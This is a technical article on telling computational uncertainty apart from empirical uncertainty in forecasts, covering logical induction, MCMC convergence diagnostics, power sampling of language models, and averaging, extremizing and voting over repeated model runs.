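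Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the axioms don't refute a sentence, its limiting probability is at least C × 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a fixed positive constant. This bound shrinks as k grows, so the probability of a complicated sentence can still settle very close to 0.

No amount of thought about the axioms would remove this doubt, so it counts as empirical uncertainty under the definition used for the coin toss, even though it doesn't depend on a future event. Only a further axiom could remove it. A flat curve can therefore be correct even on a question of pure mathematics. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a sentence is independent or just hard to prove.

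### The Benford test

For statements like those about π, the theory requires a particular hedged probability, and a forecaster that stays at 50% is wrong. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), an earlier paper by Garrabrant and others, made this requirement a minimum standard for any method that quickly assigns probabilities to uncomputed facts. Its test uses the numbers 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on, where each additional arrow means repeating the previous operation. The first is 3³ = 27, the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. The test's nth statement is that the number with n arrows begins with 1.

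The right frequency comes from Benford's law, which describes the first digits of numbers spread over many orders of magnitude. A number begins with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is between 0 and log₁₀ 2. If the fractional parts are spread evenly, the proportion of numbers that begin with 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its probabilities for these statements converge to that value. Under the law's assumptions, always forecasting 30.1% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The generalized test requires the correct probability on every similar sequence whose truth values look like independent flips of a biased coin. The paper gives an algorithm that passes this test.

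Nobody can compute the first digits beyond the first few terms to check. In a discussion of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of blog posts on the same subject, Garrabrant said the sequence's apparent randomness was an assumption and invited doubters to substitute another sequence they believe is pseudorandom. An experiment on real forecasters needs a sequence that looks random at a low compute budget but has answers the experimenter can compute.

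### How long a probability can stay flat

None of these results limits the waiting time, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable limit exists. Suppose a program could compute, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price always stays within that margin of 1. A computer could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof, and succeeds if the sentence is provable. The second looks for a margin, and a day after that margin's deadline, on which the price is still at least that margin below 1. If the sentence isn't provable, its price converges to something below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for every sentence, so no program can compute these deadlines for every theorem and margin.

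Another of their theorems leads to the same conclusion more directly. If someone changes a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. One could set every price to 60% for the first million days, and the prices of theorems would still converge to 1 afterwards. A probability can therefore stay flat for any finite time and still converge to certainty later, so a flat stretch cannot prove that the remaining doubt is empirical.

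The Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, is a real example of a long wait. It has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues cited it as a conjecture that had "quite a bit of evidence" but that mathematicians were still uncertain about. A proof would follow from the axioms and require no new observation of the world, so any doubt that a proof could remove is computational, however long it has lasted.

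Whether a probability sharpens also depends on what the extra compute is used for. Over the decades, computers have checked more and more zeros, and all of them fit the Riemann hypothesis. But the hypothesis covers infinitely many zeros, so checking them one by one can't prove it, though it could turn up a counterexample. A logical inductor doesn't necessarily become certain of a general statement even if every case it checks is true. A careful forecaster given more compute to check zeros might stay at 95% indefinitely, while compute spent on finding a proof could raise the probability to 100%. If a forecaster's probability doesn't change with more compute, the reason may therefore be only that the compute went into the wrong calculation.

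### Forecasters that are not logical inductors

An obvious objection to applying the theory to people and language models is that they are not logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues write that the algorithm is not meant for practical use. It is extremely slow, and it has no way to concentrate on one question, the way an experimenter asks a forecaster to. They suggest that the same framework could learn from camera images and theorems together, as a forecaster of world events would have to, but they leave that for later work. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), concedes that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. We therefore learn little from the theory about how a single probability moves from its first value to its limit.

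Andrew MacFie's *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) raises the more basic difficulty that no finite set of questions can affect an asymptotic standard. Every experiment uses a finite set. By the theorem about changed days, no finite record of probabilities could show whether a forecaster satisfies the logical induction criterion.

MacFie also argues that a single mathematical question has no best probability except its truth value, because a program could have the right answer built in. The alternative is to judge a method over a class of decidable questions by fixing how often each question comes up, limiting the computation allowed and comparing average scores, such as the Brier score. An experimenter does something close to this at each budget. Choosing the class takes some judgement, since a question can belong to several. For example, about 2% of all 20-digit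 numbers are prime, but about half of those with no prime factor below 400,000 are. Either figure can be the right probability for the same number, depending on how much checking the forecaster had time to do.

The argument about waiting times applies to any program whose probabilities converge to 1 on every theorem and to something lower on every other sentence, whether or not the program uses markets or traders. Most real forecasters don't meet that description, but their probabilities can still stay flat simply because they may not yet have found the useful line of reasoning.

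An experimenter can test whether a forecaster is exploitable by trying a few simple betting rules instead of all efficient traders, choosing the rules on half of the questions and testing them on the other half. If a rule such as "bet against every forecast above 80%" makes money on the second half, the forecaster is making a mistake that very little computation would correct.

Related questions can make a forecaster look badly calibrated even when its probabilities are reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of statements in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every statement in a cluster depends on whether the same distant digit of π is even. A forecaster that can't compute the digits should give each statement 50%. But if the fourth cluster is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 statements are true. An experimenter who asks fifty questions about one election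 faces the same problem, because a single result may settle most of them.

If a forecaster's probability stays flat as compute grows, that can be evidence, though never proof, that the remaining uncertainty is empirical. Suppose half the questions in a set involve only computational uncertainty and half only empirical uncertainty, and that 90% of the computational ones sharpen within 10,000 reasoning tokens while none of the empirical ones do. If a question is still flat at that point, the probability that its uncertainty is computational falls from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%. The 90% figure may be unreliable, because an experimenter can estimate it only from questions already known to have a computable answer, and these are likely to be easier than the ones still in doubt.

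## Longer Markov chains

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a standard way to approximate a posterior that would take too much compute to calculate exactly. A program moves at random among possible explanations of the data, following rules that make it spend time at each one in proportion to its posterior probability. The share of steps at which a statement is true estimates that statement's posterior probability. The compute used depends mostly on the number of steps, so it is easy to adjust.

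### How a chain estimates a probability

The two theories in the earlier example of Montreal's winter weather are A (weight 0.75, 10% chance of rain) and B (weight 0.25, 90% chance). In a realistic problem, the program can't calculate these weights, but it can calculate their ratio, 3 to 1, which is all the method needs. Each step of the method has three parts.

1. The program proposes a move, here always to the other theory.
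2. If the proposed theory has the higher weight, the program moves. If it has the lower weight, the program moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the weights, which is one in three for a move from A to B. Otherwise it stays where it is for another step.
3. The program simulates the weather under its current theory and records whether it rained.

When the program is at A 75% of the time, it moves from A to B on 0.75 × 1/3 = 25% of steps and from B to A on another 25%, so the share of steps spent at each stays constant. Rain then occurs on 30% of steps, which equals its posterior probability.

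The general form of the second part is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Write π(x) for the target probability of x and q(x′ | x) for the probability of proposing x′ from x. The program accepts the move with probability

min{1, π(x′) q(x | x′) / [π(x) q(x′ | x)]}.

The q terms correct for proposals that favour some moves over their reverse. In the weather example they cancel.

The early steps depend on where the chain started, so users discard them as burn-in. Neighbouring steps also tend to resemble each other, so a chain carries less information than the same number of independent draws. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate the average equally well. For example, if the correlation between steps k apart is 0.9 to the power k, 10,000 steps have an effective sample size of about 530.

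For a posterior of 0.3, the standard error with n effective samples is √(0.3 × 0.7 / n). The last column of the table assumes the posterior is calibrated.

| Effective samples | Standard error | Average p(1−p) of the estimate | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.420 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.189 | 0.231 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.212 |
| 10,000 | 0.0046 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The estimate settles near 0.3, and on average it becomes less sharp as it becomes more accurate. With a single sample, the estimate must be 0 or 1, which is as sharp as a forecast can be, yet its expected Brier score is twice that of the posterior. Sharpening is therefore a poor measure of progress when the forecast is a raw frequency from a chain.

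As with the Predictor, the answer to whether the posterior is below 0.4 does sharpen with a longer chain, because 0.4 is about 2.2 standard errors above 0.3 at 100 effective samples and about 22 at 10,000.

### A steady wrong answer

These standard errors assume that the chain moves freely between the theories. In practice, each theory has many adjustable details, and a chain that changes one detail at a time may have to pass through a long series of poor explanations to get from A to B. The acceptance rule rejects most moves to poor explanations. A chain that starts in A and never leaves will estimate a 10% chance of rain, which is sharper than the correct answer but 20 percentage points too low. Its apparent standard error at 10,000 effective samples will be only 0.003.

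Gelman and Rubin (1992) gave a classic demonstration in *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security*. They used the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each site on a grid points up or down and tends to agree with its neighbours. They ran the Gibbs sampler, a variant of MCMC, on a 100 × 100 grid. At each step, it redrew every site in turn, given the current state of its neighbours. They tracked the correlation between neighbouring sites, which in theory should be nearly 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.01.

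The first chain started from a random arrangement, with a correlation near 0. Over its first 500 steps, it seemed to level off after about 300, but the next 1,500 steps showed that it hadn't. Over all 2,000 steps, it seemed to settle after about 1,000. A second chain, which started with a correlation of 1, also seemed to settle within 2,000 steps, but at a higher value. At least one of the chains therefore hadn't settled, although neither showed any sign of this on its own.

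The correlation in their example has a single-peaked distribution, with no isolated regions like theories A and B. The chains were just very slow. The spread within each chain didn't reveal the problem either. *The first version of my inference from iterative simulation using parallel sequences paper* (Gelman, 2012) includes the 1990 draft, which notes that the two series had different means but roughly equal variances.

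### Comparing several chains

Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences*, made the comparison between chains into a routine check. The user starts several chains from points more widely spread than the target distribution and discards the first half of each. Let n be the number of remaining steps per chain, W the average variance within the chains, and B/n the variance between the chains' means. The variance of the target is then approximately

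V = (n−1)W/n + B/n,

and the statistic R-hat is √(V/W). If the chains are still in different places, V is much larger than W. As they come to cover the same distribution, R-hat falls towards 1.

Gelman's later chapter, *Inference and Monitoring Convergence*, gives an example with two chains of 1,000 steps from a model of how a chemical moves through the body. Each chain looked well behaved, but the two occupied different ranges. The standard deviation was about 2.5 for the combined chains and about 0.5 within each chain, so R-hat was about 5. Gelman took this to mean that the uncertainty interval might shrink by a factor of about 5 if the chains ran to convergence.

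R-hat would also detect the stuck weather chains if they started in different regions. Suppose one chain stays in A and estimates 0.1, while another stays in B and estimates 0.9. The variance within each is 0.09 and the variance between their means is 0.32, so R-hat is √(0.41/0.09), or about 2.1. But if both chains start in A, they both estimate 0.1 and R-hat is about 1. No comparison of chains can reveal a region that none of them has visited. R-hat is also about 1 if a programming error sends every chain to the same wrong distribution.

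Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2020), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, found other convergence failures that the traditional R-hat doesn't detect. They simulated four chains of 1,000 draws and gave one of them a third of the others' variance, as if it had failed to explore the extremes. The traditional R-hat stayed below 1.1, a common threshold for convergence, in all 1,000 repetitions. It also failed to detect a chain in the wrong place when the target distribution had infinite variance. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a version of R-hat based on ranks, with at least four chains, a threshold of 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. The unequal-variance problem can't arise for a single yes-or-no statement because its variance follows from its mean, but chains can agree on one statement and disagree on others.

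Several starting points are worthwhile when testing whether a probability responds to compute, because a single stuck chain also gives a flat curve. Splitting the budget among chains does leave fewer steps for sampling, since each chain spends some on its own burn-in. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, argued for one long run instead.

### Sampling from a sharpened language model

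A language model defines a probability for every possible text, so a Markov chain can also move among texts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, October 2025) used Metropolis–Hastings this way to get better answers from small open models without further training. Its target is the power distribution, which gives each complete text x a probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the text's probability under the original model and α is greater than 1 (mostly 4 in the paper).

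Suppose the only possible texts are "yes", with probability 0.6, and "no", with probability 0.4. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 0.835 and 0.165. This sharpening requires no new evidence or deduction, because the exponent multiplies the log-odds by four whatever the question is. If the original 60% was calibrated, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to about 0.295.

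The exponent applies to whole texts, including the reasoning, so it can reverse a forecast. Suppose the model reaches "yes" by one line of reasoning with probability 0.4, and "no" by three different lines with probability 0.2 each. The original model favours "no" by 0.6 to 0.4. At α = 4, the "yes" line has a weight of 0.0256 and each "no" line has a weight of 0.0016, so "yes" gets about 84%. If the model instead writes its forecast as a number, power sampling favours the most likely text, and the forecast in that text may well be 60%.

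Lowering a model's sampling temperature, which takes much less compute, raises each next token's probability to a power separately, without accounting for how probable the later text will be. In the example with four lines of reasoning, if the first token is the answer, sampling at temperature 1/4 gives "no" about 84% of the time.

Karan and Du's sampler generates text in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. It repeats this ten times before adding the next block. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the sampler generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

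The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HumanEval contains programming problems. The last column gives results for the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
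| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Low temperature alone accounts for most of these large gains, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The benchmarks count right answers, so they don't measure whether the sharpened probabilities are calibrated.

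On MATH500, accuracy was 3 to 4 percentage points higher with two steps per block than with none. Going from two steps to ten added at most another 3 to 4 points, and accuracy was roughly stable beyond ten. This plateau could mean that the chain had reached its target distribution or that it had stopped moving.

### The October 2026 critique

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, concluded that such chains stop moving. They ran 400-step chains at several values of α and compared them with a greedy hill climber, which drops the correction for the proposal (the q terms in the acceptance rule) and decides by the texts' likelihood alone. As α rose, the likelihood term came to dominate the acceptance rule, and the sampler behaved more like the hill climber, accepting almost only texts with a higher likelihood. In plots of likelihood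 over the 400 steps, the chains stagnated at very probable texts instead of exploring others.

The length of the texts helps explain this. Talwar and colleagues point out that the log-likelihoods of competing blocks differ by tens of units. A difference of 10 makes one text about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Before the correction for the proposal, the chance of accepting the less likely text is then about 1 in 3 million at α = 1.5, and far smaller at α = 4. The chain will practically never make the move at either setting, so the precise target makes little difference.

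They found a similar failure in Power-SMC (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026), a faster sampler for the same target. It extends many candidate texts in parallel, periodically copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones. With 64 candidates, the effective number of candidates fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end all the candidates descended from only six beginnings.

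If the gains come from finding likely texts, a simple search should reproduce them. Talwar and colleagues used best-of-N, generating several low-temperature answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-likelihood per token. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it scored 77.0% on MATH500, against 76.9% for Power-SMC. With the untuned Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 67.2%, against 70.6% for Power-SMC, but a variant that kept the four most likely of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens reached 70.0%.

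Their last experiment tested whether the power distribution is a good target. They fine-tuned models to match it directly, which avoids the need for a chain. This gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct its best scores of any method they tried, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH500, below its 46.6% with Power-SMC. The base model Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short answers. Every added token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short texts tend to be more probable, and the exponent magnifies their advantage. On that model, the samplers apparently avoided this problem because they never reached their target, so a chain that did converge could well give worse answers.

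Talwar and colleagues conclude that power sampling works by extracting texts to which the model already assigns high probability, and that sampling accurately from the power distribution contributes little. They have direct evidence that the chains fail to explore, but their evidence on accuracy is less direct for Karan and Du's method, because the benchmark comparison included Power-SMC but not the original Metropolis–Hastings sampler.

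### What can be said for the method

The critique does not dispute that power sampling improves accuracy, and a user who only wants right answers may not care whether the chain converged. Results from later variants also suggest that better exploration has some value in itself.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) changes where the chain rewrites the text. If the choice of proof strategy comes at token 20 of 600, a random cut falls early enough to change it only one time in thirty, so the chain mostly rewrites details. Zhou and colleagues instead cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps. In an idealized model of reasoning, they prove that the required number of steps then grows with the number of decisions in a text, whereas with random cuts it can grow with the number of tokens. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 79.0%. At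 roughly equal token budgets, their method beat best-of-N with ordinary samples in all six comparisons, and with low-temperature samples in five of six. This is the most direct evidence against the view that simple selection is just as good.

In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) run several chains at different values of α and let them exchange texts. Chains with a low α explore more widely and pass promising texts to those with a high α. With Qwen3-8B, this method scored 78.3% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The same chains without exchanges scored 76.7%, and a single chain given the same total number of tokens scored 75.3%. Lengthening the single chain did not close the gap on any of the four benchmarks they tried.

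They also found a flaw in the original sampler that more steps can't fix. A rewrite could end the text early, but later rewrites stopped at the new ending, so the text could never grow back. In a two-token example, they calculated the total variation distance from the target, which is the largest error in the probability of any event. This distance levels off at one half in the original sampler but shrinks to zero with their correction. Without the correction, all chains would drift towards short texts in the same way, so R-hat could miss the error.

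Both variants are consistent with the finding that the original chain explores poorly. Neither shows that its chains reach the power distribution on real problems, so their gains could come from a better search for likely texts.

### Sharpness from the target and sharpness from calculation

A chain that targets an ordinary posterior can also end with a probability near 0 or 1. A proper sudoku has one solution, so the clues determine whether the top-left square is a 7. Suppose a chain moves among filled-in grids and strongly favours those that break fewer rules. Early on, the square might hold a 7 in a third of the grids the chain visits. If the chain finds the solution and stays there, that share will approach 0 or 1, because the clues rule out every other grid.

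In power sampling, the experimenter adds sharpness by choosing α. In the two-text example, a perfectly converged chain would move the forecast from 0.6 to 0.835, and a different α would give a different limit from the same evidence. An experimenter can separate the effect of chain length from that of α by first lengthening the chain with α fixed at 1, then changing only α.

Control questions with known, unequal probabilities can also help, such as whether a ball drawn from an urn with 60 red balls and 40 blue ones will be red, or whether a fair die will show a six. If the model has one text for each answer and starts with the right probabilities, power sampling with α = 4 would raise the probability of a red ball from 60% to about 84% and lower the probability of a six from 17% to less than 0.2%. A forecaster that only calculated for longer would leave both unchanged. A fair coin would not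 work as a control because, if the model gives heads and tails equal probability, they stay equal under any exponent.

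## Repeated sampling, averaging and voting

Separate runs of a language model are independent, so an experimenter can easily use more compute by asking the same question many times and averaging the probabilities. More runs make the average more precise, but they don't necessarily move it toward 0 or 1.

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.9 in 60% of its runs and 0.1 in the other 40%. The average over many runs is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Its standard error is about 0.12 after ten runs, 0.04 after a hundred and 0.01 after a thousand, so more runs only give a more precise estimate of the model's average probability. The average stays near 0.58 even if the statement is that a certain 20-digit number is prime, which a calculation could settle. If one run in a hundred did the calculation properly, the average would hardly change.

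A second model might give the same statement 0.58 in every run. The two averages are identical, but the standard deviation is 0.39 for the first model's runs and zero for the second's. An experimenter who records only the average would miss this difference. When every run has the same evidence, a large spread means that many runs have missed the probability that the evidence supports, so better reasoning could still change the forecast. A small spread doesn't show that the reasoning is finished, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

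### Why averaging improves the score

Averaging does improve accuracy, and an identity gives the exact amount. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, take it from earlier work on neural networks. For forecasts pᵢ with average p̄ and an outcome y of 0 or 1,

(p̄ − y)² = mean of (pᵢ − y)² − mean of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The last term is the spread between the forecasts. In the example, if the statement is true, the mean squared error is 0.33 for single runs and 0.18 for the long-run average. If it is false, the errors are 0.49 and 0.34. Averaging reduces the error by 0.154 in both cases, so we know the size of the gain before learning whether the number is prime.

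Averaging runs also improves the score when there is nothing to compute. If half of a model's runs give a fair coin a 40% chance of heads and half give it 60%, averaging them lowers the expected Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25. An improvement in Brier score from more runs is therefore not evidence that the extra compute resolved any computational uncertainty. In the prime-number example, averaging also makes the forecast less sharp while improving its score, since p(1−p) rises from 0.09 for each run to 0.24 for the average.

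With k independent runs, the expected gain over a single run is the variance between runs times (1 − 1/k). Five runs achieve 80% of the possible gain and ten achieve 90%. Experiments fit this pattern. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which language-model agents search the news before forecasting. On 1,610 questions from prediction markets, the system's Brier score improved sharply from one run to five, then only modestly up to fifteen. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of yes-or-no forecasting questions, a single forecast scored 0.1182, the mean of ten scored 0.1140, and the median of ten scored 0.1138.

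### The ten-run experiment

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether averaging makes a model's forecasts more consistent with each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with a web search tool, forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, with ten separate runs per question. It also forecast related questions written by another model. Some asked about the opposite of the original event, and others completed a set of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. The probabilities in each group should sum to 1, and the error is the squared difference between their total and 1.

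The table shows their results, with lower numbers better. The third column is estimated from the first two, assuming the runs are independent.

| Measure | One run | Mean of ten runs | Estimate for unlimited runs | Yuan and colleagues' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1517 | 0.1417 | 0.141 | 0.1375 |
| Error for an event and its opposite | 0.047 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Error for a full set of outcomes | 0.224 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.022 |

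Averaging ten runs gives nearly all the benefit available from averaging here. It removes most of the inconsistency between the probabilities of an event and its opposite, so that inconsistency must have been mostly noise. A third measure covered chains of events in which each implies the next, such as winning by at least 5% and winning by at least 1%. Each event should be at least as probable as the one before it, and violations of this order fell by 53%.

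But averaging hardly helps with full sets of outcomes. Even with unlimited runs, the sum of the probabilities would typically differ from 1 by about 0.4. Anyone can detect this systematic error without knowing the outcome, because it is a failure to infer something that the model's own forecasts imply.

Yuan and colleagues propose a method in which a small model, fine-tuned on past outcomes, takes the forecasts and reasoning for about seven related questions and revises all the forecasts. The revised forecasts were much more consistent than the ten-run mean. Their Brier score was also better, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

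A plain average of probabilities apparently leaves out useful information in the written reasoning. In one variant of the method, the small model read ten runs on the same question instead of related questions, and its Brier score was 0.138. In another, it saw related questions and their probabilities but not the reasoning, and its score was worse, at 0.148. Both variants were trained on outcomes, so training alone doesn't explain the difference.

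A language model that hasn't been trained to combine forecasts may do worse than their simple mean. Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read ten forecasts and produce a final one, and it scored 0.1168, worse than the simple mean. They found that it gave too much weight to outliers. A version that could run further searches to settle disagreements did better, scoring 0.1125, but it had new evidence.

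New evidence is a problem for the ten-run experiment too. Each run did its own searches, so some of the gain from averaging may come from reading more articles.

Yuan and colleagues also tried using the spread between runs directly. They moved each forecast toward the average for its group of related questions, and moved it further when the runs disagreed more. The best version lowered the Brier score by only 1.6%. This small gain is weak evidence that the spread isn't useful, because the group's average is an odd target. If a group contained only an event and its opposite, the average would be about 50% however likely the event was.

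### An average of calibrated forecasts is too hedged

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, unless one forecast gets all the weight.

For example, suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two calibrated forecasters each see a different clue. Each clue alone moves the probability to either 80% or 20%, and the clues are independent once we know whether the event happens. When both forecasters say 80%, their average is 80%. But each clue multiplies the odds by four, so together they make the odds 16 to 1, or about 94%. The average is too hedged because it adds nothing for the second clue, as if that clue repeated the first.

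The identity for squared error leads to the same result. Let D be the expected spread between the forecasts. Averaging lowers the expected Brier score by D, compared with the mean score of the individual forecasts, and raises the expected value of p(1−p) by D. These two quantities are equal for any calibrated forecast. If the individual forecasts are calibrated, the quantities therefore differ by 2D after averaging, so the average is calibrated only if D is zero. In the example with two clues, D is 0.029. The average has a Brier score of 0.131, but its stated probabilities imply an expected score of 0.189.

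*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, says that pooling more diverse probability forecasts makes the combined forecast less sharp and may make it underconfident, because the disagreement between forecasts spreads out the combined distribution.

Whether this applies to repeated runs of one model depends on why the runs differ. If each run uses a different relevant consideration and is calibrated given that consideration, the runs resemble the two forecasters, and their average is too hedged. If the runs differ only by random noise, the single runs are overconfident and the theorem's premise fails. Suppose the model that varies between 0.9 and 0.1 does so on a thousand statements, 580 of them true, and the variation is unrelated to which ones are true. Then the statements it gives 0.9 in any one run are true only 58% of the time, and the average forecast of 0.58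 is calibrated.

### Extremizing

The usual remedy for a hedged average is to push it outward, which forecasters call extremizing. A common formula multiplies the log-odds by a factor d:

log[p̂/(1−p̂)] = d × log[p̄/(1−p̄)].

With d = 2, an average of 80% becomes 94%, the correct answer for the two clues. With d = √3 ≈ 1.73, 60% becomes 67% and 80% becomes 92%. Power sampling uses the same arithmetic when it raises the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to a power.

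*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, a 2014 paper by Baron and colleagues, gives a reason for this adjustment that applies even when all forecasters have the same information. The probability scale is compressed at its ends, so random errors push an average toward 50%. Suppose the right probability is 95%, and one run's log-odds are too high by 2 while another's are too low by 2. The runs give 99% and 72%, which average to 86%. The median does not have this bias, and arguably neither does the mean of the log-odds.

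The more common justification for extremizing is that forecasters have different information. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* accepts that the practice has performed well, but objects that it gives the analyst a free parameter to choose. In the two-clue example, the right factor is 2 because the clues are independent, but it would be 1 if both forecasters had seen the same clue. Both forecasts are 80% in either case, so the analyst can't determine the right factor from the forecasts alone.

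The factor √3 comes from a theoretical result by Neyman and Roughgarden. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), they look for a rule with a good worst-case guarantee when experts' information overlaps in a restricted way. Their factor depends on the number of experts and approaches √3 as that number grows. They also describe one case where not extremizing is best and another where extremizing a lot is best.

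Their rule moves the average away from the prior, whereas the log-odds formula moves it away from 50%, which can be the opposite direction. If the prior is 10% and the experts average 30%, their rule raises the forecast above 30%, while the log-odds formula with d = √3 lowers it to 19%.

Alur and colleagues multiplied log-odds by √3 because they believe language models hedge too much, probably because of training on human feedback. One of their examples is a forecast by OpenAI's o3 on whether a US corporate bond index would rise over a month. The model started at 62%, listed some risks and settled on 60%. The index rose, but o3's reasoning also included a historical base rate of about 61%, so the drop to 60% may not have been hedging. In a clearer example, o3 went from 98% to 97% on whether a swimming record would survive the month, explicitly to hedge against unknowns.

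The aggregate result is better evidence. Extremizing the mean of ten forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This gain of 0.0064 is larger than the 0.0042 from going from one run to ten, even though the correction doesn't use the model again. Fitting the correction to a different set of questions instead gave a score of 0.1104.

The correction does not always help. Yuan and colleagues applied the same factor to GPT-5.1's initial forecasts, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The two studies used different models and questions, and Alur and colleagues extremized averages, which are more likely than single forecasts to be too hedged.

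Ranjan and Gneiting fit a flexible correction curve to past forecasts and outcomes, using rain forecasts as an example. The correction is then based on data instead of the analyst's guess, but it still involves no further thought about the question.

An experimenter who varies the compute budget must hold d constant, like the exponent in power sampling, or leave out extremizing. Raising d along with the number of runs would by itself make the probabilities sharper as compute grows.

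### Larger and more varied crowds

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between runs. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.8, even averaging unlimited runs removes only a fifth of the error variance. Aitchison and colleagues therefore asked whether it is better to draw a fixed number of samples from several models than from one.

They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. They gathered the evidence in advance and put it in fixed prompts, so that separate searches would not confound the results. Their pool had four well-known models and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had fine-tuned for forecasting. They used a rescaled logarithmic score, on which always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

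The best combination of five samples had two from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 and choosing the best remaining combination worsened the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened it by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were similar enough for one to replace the other.

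The evidence for mixing models is suggestive, but the study has limitations. It allowed at most three samples per model, so it could not have found that five samples from one model are best. It also chose the best of 101 possible teams on the same 113 questions it used to score them, and it gave no confidence intervals.

These results can hold even if *Forecast combinations* is right to warn that diversity can harm a pool of probability forecasts. In the identity, the spread D improves the average's Brier score relative to its members and makes the average more hedged by the same amount. A diverse crowd can therefore produce a forecast that is more accurate than its members' forecasts but still too cautious.

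Adding weaker forecasters can cancel the benefit of averaging. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared teams of forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. The team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 points per question against the professionals (0 means equal performance), and the difference was not significant. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. The bots differ in more than the number of samples, so this isn't a controlled test of compute, but it does show that a forecast made with far more total computation can be much worse.

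### Voting

When answers are discrete, an experimenter can take a majority vote instead of an average. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, suppose each run votes "true" if its probability is above 50%. With enough runs, the majority almost always votes "true". The median of the same runs is 0.9 and the mean is 0.58. The sharpness of the result depends on how the experimenter combines the runs, even though the model's reasoning is the same.

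Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, analysed voting by separating questions a model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of samples and another in 40%. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a majority of samples is right for each question.

| Samples per vote | Right on the first question | Right on the second question | Mean accuracy | Chance that two separate votes agree |
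|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 50% | 57% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 96% |

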